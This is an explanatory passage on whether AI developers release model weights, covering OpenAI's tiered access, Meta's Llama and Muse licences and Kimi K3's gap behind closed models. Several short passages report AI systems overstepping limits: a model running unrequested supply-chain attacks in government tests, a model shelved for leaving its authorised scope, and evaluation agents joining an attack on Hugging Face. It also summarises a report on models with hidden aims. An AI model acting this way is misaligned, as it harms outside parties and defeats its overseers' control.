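| Participants in Daybreak, an OpenAI access programme | Less restrictive cyber safeguards, which OpenAI plans to phase in |
| Selected organisations | The general model, from the first day |
| Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans, and customers of the API and of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds | The general model a little later; it refuses advanced hacking requests |
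| Everyone else | No access to the weights |

OpenAI uses tiers because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A bank's security team wants a model that can find a way into the bank's network before a thief does. Giving everyone that ability would also help the thief, but removing it entirely would leave the bank less safe.

OpenAI had described this approach in its 2024 comment to the US government, so it didn't invent the argument to market Astra. It wrote that if a model posed severe risks, the developer could limit API access and warn the operators of critical infrastructure so that they had time to prepare. It compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it.

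But under a stricter rule in the same document, OpenAI would not deploy a "High" or "Critical" model, or even train a "Critical" one, unless its safeguards could bring the risk down to "Medium". OpenAI has since rewritten its safety framework, so selling Astra doesn't necessarily break the current rules. In the 2025 version, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause allows for the kind of race Bostrom describes. Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) the clause meant that none of what OpenAI says about AI safety "is carved in stone".

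Restricting who can use Astra addresses only part of the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) on targets outside its task, without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An honest customer could set off such an attack by giving the model an ordinary task, so vetting customers does little to prevent it.

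### Models kept inside the company

The public cannot use some of OpenAI's models at all. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model. Mathematicians can check the proofs, many of which are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. But they can't give the model problems of their own, so they see only the results OpenAI chose to publish.

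Internal deployment matters most if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company has a model that lets its researchers do two months' work in one, and its rivals have nothing similar. The company gains a month on them every month, and its next model may speed up the work further. If it releases nothing for a year, outsiders will judge it by a product well behind what its staff are using.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes two risks of companies using their own AI systems internally. A model with hidden aims could help build its successors before anyone had checked it properly, or a small group inside a company could gain enormous power without the public or the government noticing. The report recommends that companies control and monitor internal use as they would a public release, and tell governments about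 their most capable internal systems.

OpenAI has begun to automate its research, though people still do much of the work. In September 2026 it said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security noted that humans had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

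Internal use can also harm outsiders. METR reported that about 700 AI agents, which OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation, joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Rules about who may buy a model could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

According to OpenAI (2025), its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until it is satisfied that the company has resolved any safety concerns. This power is of little use for a model that the company never plans to release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes a mandate that also covers model development, but says the committee only "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

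Bostrom distinguished openness about code from openness about capabilities and plans. OpenAI could tell governments what its unreleased models can do without publishing their weights, which would be a drastic way to keep outsiders informed. Bostrom warned that the second kind of openness might also intensify the race, since rivals would learn how far ahead the leader was.

### Caution or commercial interest

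One reading of this record is that OpenAI became more cautious as its models became more capable, as Sutskever and the charter had predicted before the company had a product to sell. OpenAI published GPT-2 after finding little misuse, published gpt-oss after trying to misuse it, and restricted Astra when the model's hacking ability passed a threshold. The API also let OpenAI catch state-backed hackers it could not have stopped otherwise.

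The other reading is that OpenAI presented a commercial decision as caution. By 2017 the founders believed AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, and a company can't easily raise that much by giving its best work away. In 2020 OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for staying closed, and in 2023 Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason. Altman expressed regret about being closed only after a rival had made openness popular, and OpenAI then gave away a model weaker than its flagship.

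Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax forms. Critics sometimes cite this too, but it is weak evidence because the mission sentence in the 2018 charter didn't contain the word either.

A commercial motive fits OpenAI's practice from 2020 to 2024 better than a safety motive does. OpenAI told the US government in March 2024 that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". If danger had been the main reason for keeping GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, that assessment should have led OpenAI to consider publishing at least GPT-3. Sutskever's own ranking of the reasons makes it less likely that OpenAI was mainly worried about dangers it hadn't found yet, though that worry would have been reasonable.

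The case that OpenAI acted out of caution is stronger for 2026, because the company gave up sales. It lost a product launch by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and it withheld Astra's full hacking abilities from ordinary customers, who would presumably have paid for them. A company might also accept such losses to avoid lawsuits or new laws, so they don't prove that OpenAI's leaders put safety first. They are still better evidence of its motives than anything OpenAI has written about them.

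OpenAI has always had both safety and financial reasons to withhold the weights of its best model, and it would have both reasons to withhold those of an AGI. In the principles it published in 2026, OpenAI predicted periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* interprets this as reserving the right to restrict access. Sutskever had told Musk much the same thing less than a month after they announced the company.

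## Meta's Llama and Muse models

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began giving away its main language models in 2023, while OpenAI was selling access to its own. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it had no model sales to lose. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of a new flagship model, and in July it began charging developers to use the model. Meta has since resumed publishing weights, but not those of its best models.

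### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion weights. According to Meta, the version with 13 billion did better than GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times its size. Meta offered the weights only to researchers, who had to apply and agree not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

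Meta got some websites to remove their copies, but by then the files had spread, as Stable Diffusion's had the year before.

The leak also showed Meta what outsiders would do with its work. Within two weeks, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smaller models on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest one to follow instructions. Meta could learn from both projects without paying for them. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticising the company's handling of the release. Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2 for anyone, including businesses, to download.

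### The Llama licences

Meta called Llama 2 and its successors open source, but they did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Meta kept the training data private, and its licences restricted who could use the models and what for.

Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a special licence, which it could refuse at its "sole discretion", according to Today Headline's *Meta releases Llama 4, a new crop of flagship AI models*. The limit applied only to companies that were already that large when Meta released the model, so it stopped Meta's biggest rivals from using Llama freely but didn't restrict start-ups that grew later. Meta also prohibited certain uses, and until mid-2024 it didn't let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other language models, which ruled out most distillation.

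When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it barred people and companies based in the EU from using or distributing the models, probably because of EU rules on AI and data, according to Today Headline. A hospital in Lyon, for example, could legally build on Llama 3 but not on Llama 4, although Meta described both as open.

Companies also have a legal reason to use the open-source label loosely. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks.

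### Zuckerberg's case for open release

Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, defended Meta's policy on the day it released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model so far. His main commercial argument was that Meta didn't sell access to models. OpenAI would have lost income by publishing GPT-4, but Meta's income from Instagram advertisements doesn't depend on keeping Llama private.

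Zuckerberg also didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's platform. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) includes his complaint about Apple, which takes a share of app sales and limits what apps can do on its devices. He believed Meta could have built much better services without those limits. If everyone came to rely on a few closed AI models, their owners could treat Meta the way Apple had.

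A widely used open model would make this less likely and also lower Meta's costs. When a chip company tunes its hardware for Llama, or a student finds a way to run it with less memory, Meta can use the improvement too. Meta had already saved money by publishing its data centre designs, because suppliers adopted them and made standard parts more cheaply. Zuckerberg told developers, to attract them, that running Llama 3.1 405B themselves would cost about half as much as using a closed model like GPT-4o. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* reports his claim that people had downloaded Llama a billion times by March 2025, though one company can account for thousands of downloads.

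Skeptics thought Meta was giving away a powerful model because it had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the market, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). This is compatible with what Zuckerberg wrote. A company that is behind loses few sales by publishing its model, and a good free model makes it harder for the leaders to charge high prices.

He also made a public-interest argument, writing that open source would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of" a small number of companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Unlike his commercial argument, which worked only as long as Meta had no models to sell, this one applies to any company at any time.

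### The economics of giving weights away

Invented figures for two models show how the commercial argument can stop working. They rest on the simplifying assumption that publishing the weights eliminates all profit from the API, because other hosts will offer the same model at close to cost.

| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Value to Meta's own apps, whether open or closed | $300 million | $4 billion |
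| Extra gain from outsiders' improvements, if open | $80 million | $300 million |
| Profit from the API, if closed | $30 million | $2 billion |
| **Net result if open** | **$280 million gain** | **$700 million loss** |
| **Net result if closed** | **$230 million gain** | **$1 billion gain** |

Meta should publish the early model because outsiders' improvements are worth $80 million and it would give up only $30 million in sales. It should keep the later model closed because publishing it would mean giving up $2 billion to gain $300 million.

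The training cost matters when Meta decides whether to train a model. It doesn't directly affect the choice to publish either model's weights, because Meta has already spent the money by then. If Meta planned to give the later model away, it would expect to lose $700 million, so it would either plan to sell access or not build the model.

As models become more capable, API profits could rise faster than the gains from openness. A more capable model can do work that customers will pay much more for, and it is usually larger, so fewer students and hobbyists have the hardware to experiment with it. But a company that spends $5 billion on a mediocre model won't have much to sell and might still do better by publishing it.

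Meta could afford the $700 million loss in the table, which is a little over 1% of the $59.36 billion in advertising revenue that PPC Land (2026) reports for a single quarter. A chief executive who cared enough about openness could treat the loss as a minor expense, but Meta's whole AI budget would be much harder to treat that way. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and by October 2026 it expected to spend as much as $145 billion that year, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. At the same quarterly rate, $145 billion is about 60% of a year's advertising revenue. Some of this spending improves Meta's apps and advertising, but shareholders will reasonably ask what the rest earns.

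### How Meta closed its best model

By 2025 Llama was no longer the obvious choice of open-weight model. DeepSeek's models had matched or beaten it, and Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had made them so cheaply. Meta then spent heavily on hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* took this to mean that Meta probably wouldn't release its most advanced AI to the public. A Meta spokesperson said the company's position hadn't changed, because it had never released everything it developed and expected to keep training both open and closed models.

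Meta released Muse Spark, the new group's first model, in April 2026. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and selected users could try it through an API, but nobody could download it. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first model without open weights, which is too strong if the spokesperson was right about earlier unreleased models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that Meta launched version 1.1 in July and began selling access to its models for the first time. It charged less than its rivals. Because Meta now sold access to its models, Zuckerberg's main commercial argument from 2024 no longer applied to it.

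Wang has said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance, TechCentral.ie reports. Safety alone doesn't explain very well why Meta kept Muse Spark closed at first. In August the model was still weaker than the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. In October Meta published the weights of a later version. If the first version had been too dangerous to publish, the later one should have been at least as dangerous. Meta gave it extra safety training, but anyone with the weights and some skill can undo that, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Meta may have needed the six months for testing, but the simpler explanation is that it wanted to sell its newest model first.

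### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on one graphics card. Meta made it by distilling a larger Muse model down to 30 billion weights, according to Hugging Face (2026). Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that, unlike Llama's, doesn't limit the size of the user's company.

The same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. Zuckerberg presented the return to open models partly as a contest with Chinese developers, who led the field. He asked the US government to loosen restrictions on training data and spoke in favour of distillation, which Meta's own licences had once restricted, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*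 (2026).

Meta kept its promise about nine weeks later, releasing Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Arab 48's *Meta makes "Muse Spark" available for download and local use* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, confirms that Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, or piece of a word. In each specialised layer, it picks 8 of 256 groups of weights, known as experts. This saves computation, but the computer must still store all the weights, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta says that two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, can run the model together.

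Wang called it the most capable American open-weight model. In Meta's own tests, it scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, but it did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools.

Three days earlier, on 12 October, Meta had announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it did not publish. Wonder is available through Meta's API and coding tool, and Wonder Full is available to subscribers who pay $50 or $200 a month. Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

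This arrangement makes commercial sense. Suppose Meta expects $2 billion in profit from selling its best model. If it also publishes an older one, it might lose $200 million of that because some customers will settle for the free model. If outsiders' work on the older model is worth $250 million to Meta, it still gains $50 million overall. The older the published model is, the fewer customers Meta loses, but the less reason developers have to choose it over a Chinese one.

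### What Meta's policy means for AGI

*The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, called for giving every person "the ability to direct" superintelligence and warned against restricting it to a few institutions. But much of his proposal is for access to Meta's own service. Billions of people would get free versions, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. Users would choose what to ask for, but Meta would keep the weights and could change the model or its terms. Meta could carry out this plan without publishing its best model.

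TechCentral.ie contrasts Meta's decision to keep Wonder closed with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for rivals to keep their most powerful models secret. In his defence, Wonder is not secret, since anyone can pay to use it. But its customers depend on Meta much as Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on Apple.

Meta was able to close its best model because its earlier openness was only a policy. The licences gave people rights to the Llama models they already had, but no right to a successor. Zuckerberg has since promised that independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. This could stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model, but published accounts of the plan don't mention any power to make Meta publish a safe one. An outside group that wanted a guarantee of open AGI would need a contract or a law.

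Without one, Meta would have very strong commercial reasons to keep an AGI closed. It could earn far more by selling a system that could do most paid work than it could save through outsiders' improvements. Meta might still publish an AGI later, once it had something better. The public could then download a system that met the definition while Meta kept a stronger one, perhaps already using it to develop the next.

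Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, objects to Zuckerberg's whole plan. After AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, he asked what makes Meta think that it "or anyone" could control something so much smarter (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, Meta wouldn't be in control even if it kept the weights closed, and publishing them would spread the danger.

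## Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3, and eleven days later it published the weights. K3 came close enough to the best American models to raise the question of whether the first AGI might be a model that anyone can download. The answer depends on how far open models are behind closed ones, and on what that lag would mean if progress sped up. Nobody can yet measure a lag in reaching AGI, in the usual broad sense of the term, so all the estimates come from narrower tests.

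### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and can take in about a million tokens of text and images at once. Like Meta's Muse Spark Open, it divides most of its weights into experts. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model picks 16 of 896 experts for each token and so uses only 104 billion weights at a time. The card also compares K3 with the two closed models that Moonshot considered stronger overall.

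| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Long programming jobs (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Real software problems (FrontierSWE) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Expert exam questions, no tools (HLE) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and some of K3's wins are less impressive than they look. For example, Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of the long programming tasks, and Moonshot admits this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

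K3 also did well in independent tests. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests by the evaluator Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, and that K3 tied with Sol in the broader text ranking. But Moonshot AI concedes a "noticeable gap in user experience" with both closed models in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). It also warns that K3 can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf.

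### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says the company published the weights to help research and speed up the adoption of frontier AI. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* lists research into AGI as another of the company's stated aims. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* also points out a business reason. Other companies can run K3 on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's servers would allow. This is especially useful to a Chinese company, because US export rules make it hard to buy more of the best chips.

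Publishing weights also helps with foreign customers who don't trust Chinese servers. John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, warned that Chinese AI companies could pass customers' data to their government (Business Standard, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). A hospital that runs K3 on its own computers doesn't have to send Moonshot any data.

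Moonshot has also found a way to keep some of the income from a model it publishes. In the invented figures for Meta's models, other hosts sold a published model at close to cost, which eliminated the developer's profit. K3's licence makes this harder. Willison (2026) quotes a clause that requires any business selling access to models, with revenue above $20 million over twelve months, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. If the agreements give Moonshot a share of these sales, it earns money even when K3 runs on other companies'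 chips.

This licence is stricter than Moonshot's earlier ones. In July 2025, the company only required very large commercial users of Kimi K2 to display the model's name. Neither licence meets the Open Source Initiative's standard, and Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" instead of open source.

In a November 2026 report, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, argued that Beijing is using government support, low prices and wide distribution to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. This may be true, but commercial motives alone could explain these releases. For example, Z.ai, another Beijing company that publishes its models' weights, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value reached about $65 billion in July 2026, according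 to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A company valued at about 600 times its revenue has more to gain from becoming widely used than from protecting this year's sales.

Most of these motives would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead. Moonshot published K3 while two closed models were ahead of it. If Moonshot had the best model in the world, it would face the same choice as Meta and OpenAI.

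### The hardware needed to run K3

Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. Its 2.8 trillion weights therefore need 1.4 terabytes of memory. The download is 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts of the model need more than 4 bits per weight. Running the model also requires memory for the text it is processing.

In January, Willison expected that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory, at $10,000 each, could run the earlier Kimi K2.5. K3 takes up 1,560 gigabytes, slightly more than three of these computers can hold, so it would need at least four, for about $40,000. Hobbyists can use less memory by loading experts from disk as needed. One hobbyist ran K2.5 this way on a computer with 128 gigabytes, at about 1.7 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes almost ten minutes. K3 would probably be slower on the same computer,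 because it uses more than three times as many weights for each token.

Moonshot recommends running K3 on a system with at least 64 AI chips for efficiency. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, a 64-chip system would cost $256 an hour, or about $2.2 million a year, which a university could afford but a family couldn't.

Hardware would matter even more for an AGI. Suppose Moonshot released an AGI's weights for free, and each copy needed the same 64 chips and could do the work of 500 people. A university with 64 chips could run one copy and gain the equivalent of 500 workers. A company with 640,000 chips could use the same weights to run 10,000 copies and gain the equivalent of five million workers.

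The university would still have gained something important, because Moonshot couldn't switch off the university's copy, and the university's researchers could examine and alter the model without asking. But it would depend on whoever sold or rented it the chips. Governments can restrict chips more easily than copies of a file. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Chip makers also gain when people run their own models. A week after K3's announcement, Nvidia helped lead an industry letter in favour of open weights. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider adoption of such models could increase Nvidia's chip sales.

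### Who uses open-weight models

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models heavily. According to the House committees' November report, summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of the token requests that Americans sent through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Mozilla reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models that month were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

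The committees correctly warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't send its requests through OpenRouter. But the data also leave out a lot of closed-model use. People who use the ChatGPT app don't go through OpenRouter either, and a company that has settled on Claude can buy access directly from Anthropic.

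Suppose OpenRouter handles 100 units of work, 60 of them by open models. Elsewhere, companies do 100 units on their own copies of open models and buy 900 units directly from closed developers. Open models then do 160 of the 1,100 units, or about 15%. If companies instead did 300 units on their own copies and bought only 100 directly, open models would do 360 of 500 units, or 72%, even though their share on OpenRouter would still be 60%.

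Surveys can include people who run their own copies of a model. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But a student who tried a small model once counts the same in a survey as a bank that uses one all day. Open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common difficulty was infrastructure cost, mentioned by 27% of developers, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

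The committees also questioned three companies. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, DoorDash uses several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor coding tool, on Kimi K2.5. All three said they chose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. According to the report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

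Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor can take its time, since Moonshot can't recall the weights behind Composer 2. But it will need another model to build on, and the committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

### How researchers measure the lag

An open model's lag is usually measured as the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

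This method can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. When GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody knew how long open models would take to match it. K3 reached 57.1 the next month. The lag is also measured from a closed model's public release, so if a company's staff use a model for three months before selling it, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one.

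Several organisations have made such estimates with different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index. Mozilla used METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's later page, *Open-weight models* (2026), covers two narrower abilities.

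| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May | The best open models since January 2026, on a broad index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
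| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of model can't explain all the differences, because estimates of GLM-5.2's lag alone range from 3.4 to about 6 months. Much of the difference comes from the tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and GPT-5.5 at 81.0%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers can train a model on problems like those in a public test, even if they don't mean to cheat. PortBench may also be harder, which would leave more room for the better model to pull ahead. Every model scored at least 95% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so these could hardly show any gap.

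*How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also explains how private tests can overstate the gap. People who want to keep their test questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

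The lag also depends on when it is measured. Mozilla reported that on 1 September the best open model was five points behind on Epoch's index, compared with an average gap of eight. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. The lag is usually shortest just after an open model is released and grows until the next one comes out.

AGI requires broad ability on unfamiliar problems, so CAISI's overall estimate of a six-month gap is probably a better guide than the shorter estimates. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also put K3 about six months behind, and at least four. This is an informed guess, but it is based on practical use as well as test scores.

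### What a lag means when progress speeds up

Suppose the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every D months, and open models are L months behind. The best models' task length has doubled L/D times since it matched the open models' current level, so it is now 2^(L/D) times theirs. With Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag and a doubling time of 5.5 months, L/D is 0.8 and the ratio is about 1.74. When open models can do tasks that take a person seven hours, the best models can do tasks that take about twelve.

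The same lag gives the leader a much larger advantage if the doubling time gets shorter.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 4.4 months | Leader's task length compared with the open model's | Leader's task length if the open model manages 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 0.8 | 1.74 times | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2.1 times | 15 hours |
| 2 months | 2.2 | 4.6 times | 32 hours |
| 1 month | 4.4 | 21 times | 148 hours |

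In the last row, the open model can do a day's work, and the closed one can do a project that takes nearly four working weeks. To keep the leader's advantage at 1.74 times, open developers would have to cut their lag from 4.4 months to about 24 days. This is the point of thezvi's comment that K3 is fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now".

The formula assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate, but in Mozilla's own fit, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would make up the 0.8 doublings and overtake closed ones in about eleven months. This result is a reason to distrust the trends. Each fit covers only a few models, and a company that is catching up can copy methods the leader had to discover, but copying gets harder as it draws level.

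A leader's advantage matters most in a contest, such as two companies competing for customers or two armies fighting. It matters less for misuse, because a virus designed with last year's model is just as deadly. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, a 2025 blog post, argued this against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The post asked why a model that is terrifying in 2028 would be harmless in 2029, when everyone can download its equal. One of the scenario's authors replied that by then, far more capable AI systems would be watching for terrorist groups and would know how to stop them, though he admitted he wasn't confident. The owners of those systems would also have to use them to protect everyone, and have defences ready before the open model comes out.

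### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a wider gap

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which the blog post quotes, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence" between the best closed models and open ones. He argued that the leading companies were developing almost all the important new methods and had stopped publishing them.

The measured lag has since shortened. The blog post cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models were about a year behind, while most of the 2026 estimates are four to seven months. The gap in task length has probably narrowed too. A one-year lag gives the leader an advantage of more than 1.74 times unless task length takes longer than 15 months to double (12 ÷ 15 = 0.8, and 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), and progress was almost certainly faster than that.

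The trend isn't entirely clear, though, because researchers measured the lag in different ways. AISI, which has tracked hacking ability for several years, found that the lag was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and then fell to 4–7 months. On Epoch's broad index, the average lag rose slightly, from three months in an earlier estimate to four. These figures also don't refute Aschenbrenner's argument about unpublished methods, since those methods may so far have appeared mainly in models that outsiders can't use.

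### Distillation

Chinese developers may have kept up partly by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic alleged large-scale distillation in 2026, and The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the companies that have faced such accusations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation.

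Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique. Meta used it on its own model to make Muse Glimmer. The House committees object to companies that distill a model by using fake accounts, hiding behind networks of other people's computers or breaking the developer's terms of service. According to their November report, federal investigations found Chinese developers using fake accounts and hiding behind such networks. This is stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation, although the committees' chairmen have been campaigning against Chinese AI.

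The evidence about particular models is weaker. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. thezvi calls K3 "somewhat distilled". A model can also learn to answer like another from text people have posted online, so similar answers don't prove that a company broke the rules.

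Distillation is unlikely to explain all of K3's ability. Moonshot says K3's new design and training methods turn computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's did, and answers copied from Claude wouldn't supply a new design. But if distillation explains even a month or two of K3's catching up with closed models, blocking it would lengthen the lag. A closed developer could block distillation completely by not releasing its best model, because other companies would then have no access to its answers.

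### Whether AGI could be open from the start

A developer that kept an AGI inside the company could also use it for research. An early version of K3 did most of the optimisation of certain low-level programs late in its own development, so open developers can automate research too, though they would have a weaker model and probably fewer chips. If the leading company's AGI sped up its research, its lead would grow, and outsiders wouldn't see this in any measured lag until the company released something.

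Open developers would have a better chance if the last step to AGI turned out to be a simple idea. For example, after OpenAI showed that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were effective, other developers reproduced the approach within months. A commenter on the blog post mentions a tiny model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, but stayed very bad at everything else. If AGI instead requires a training run that only three or four companies can afford, knowing how it works won't help most open developers much.

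A closed leader might also slow down voluntarily. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave open developers more time to catch up with its public models. But OpenAI still has the shelved model, so the lag measured from public models could shrink even if open developers are no closer to OpenAI's best model.

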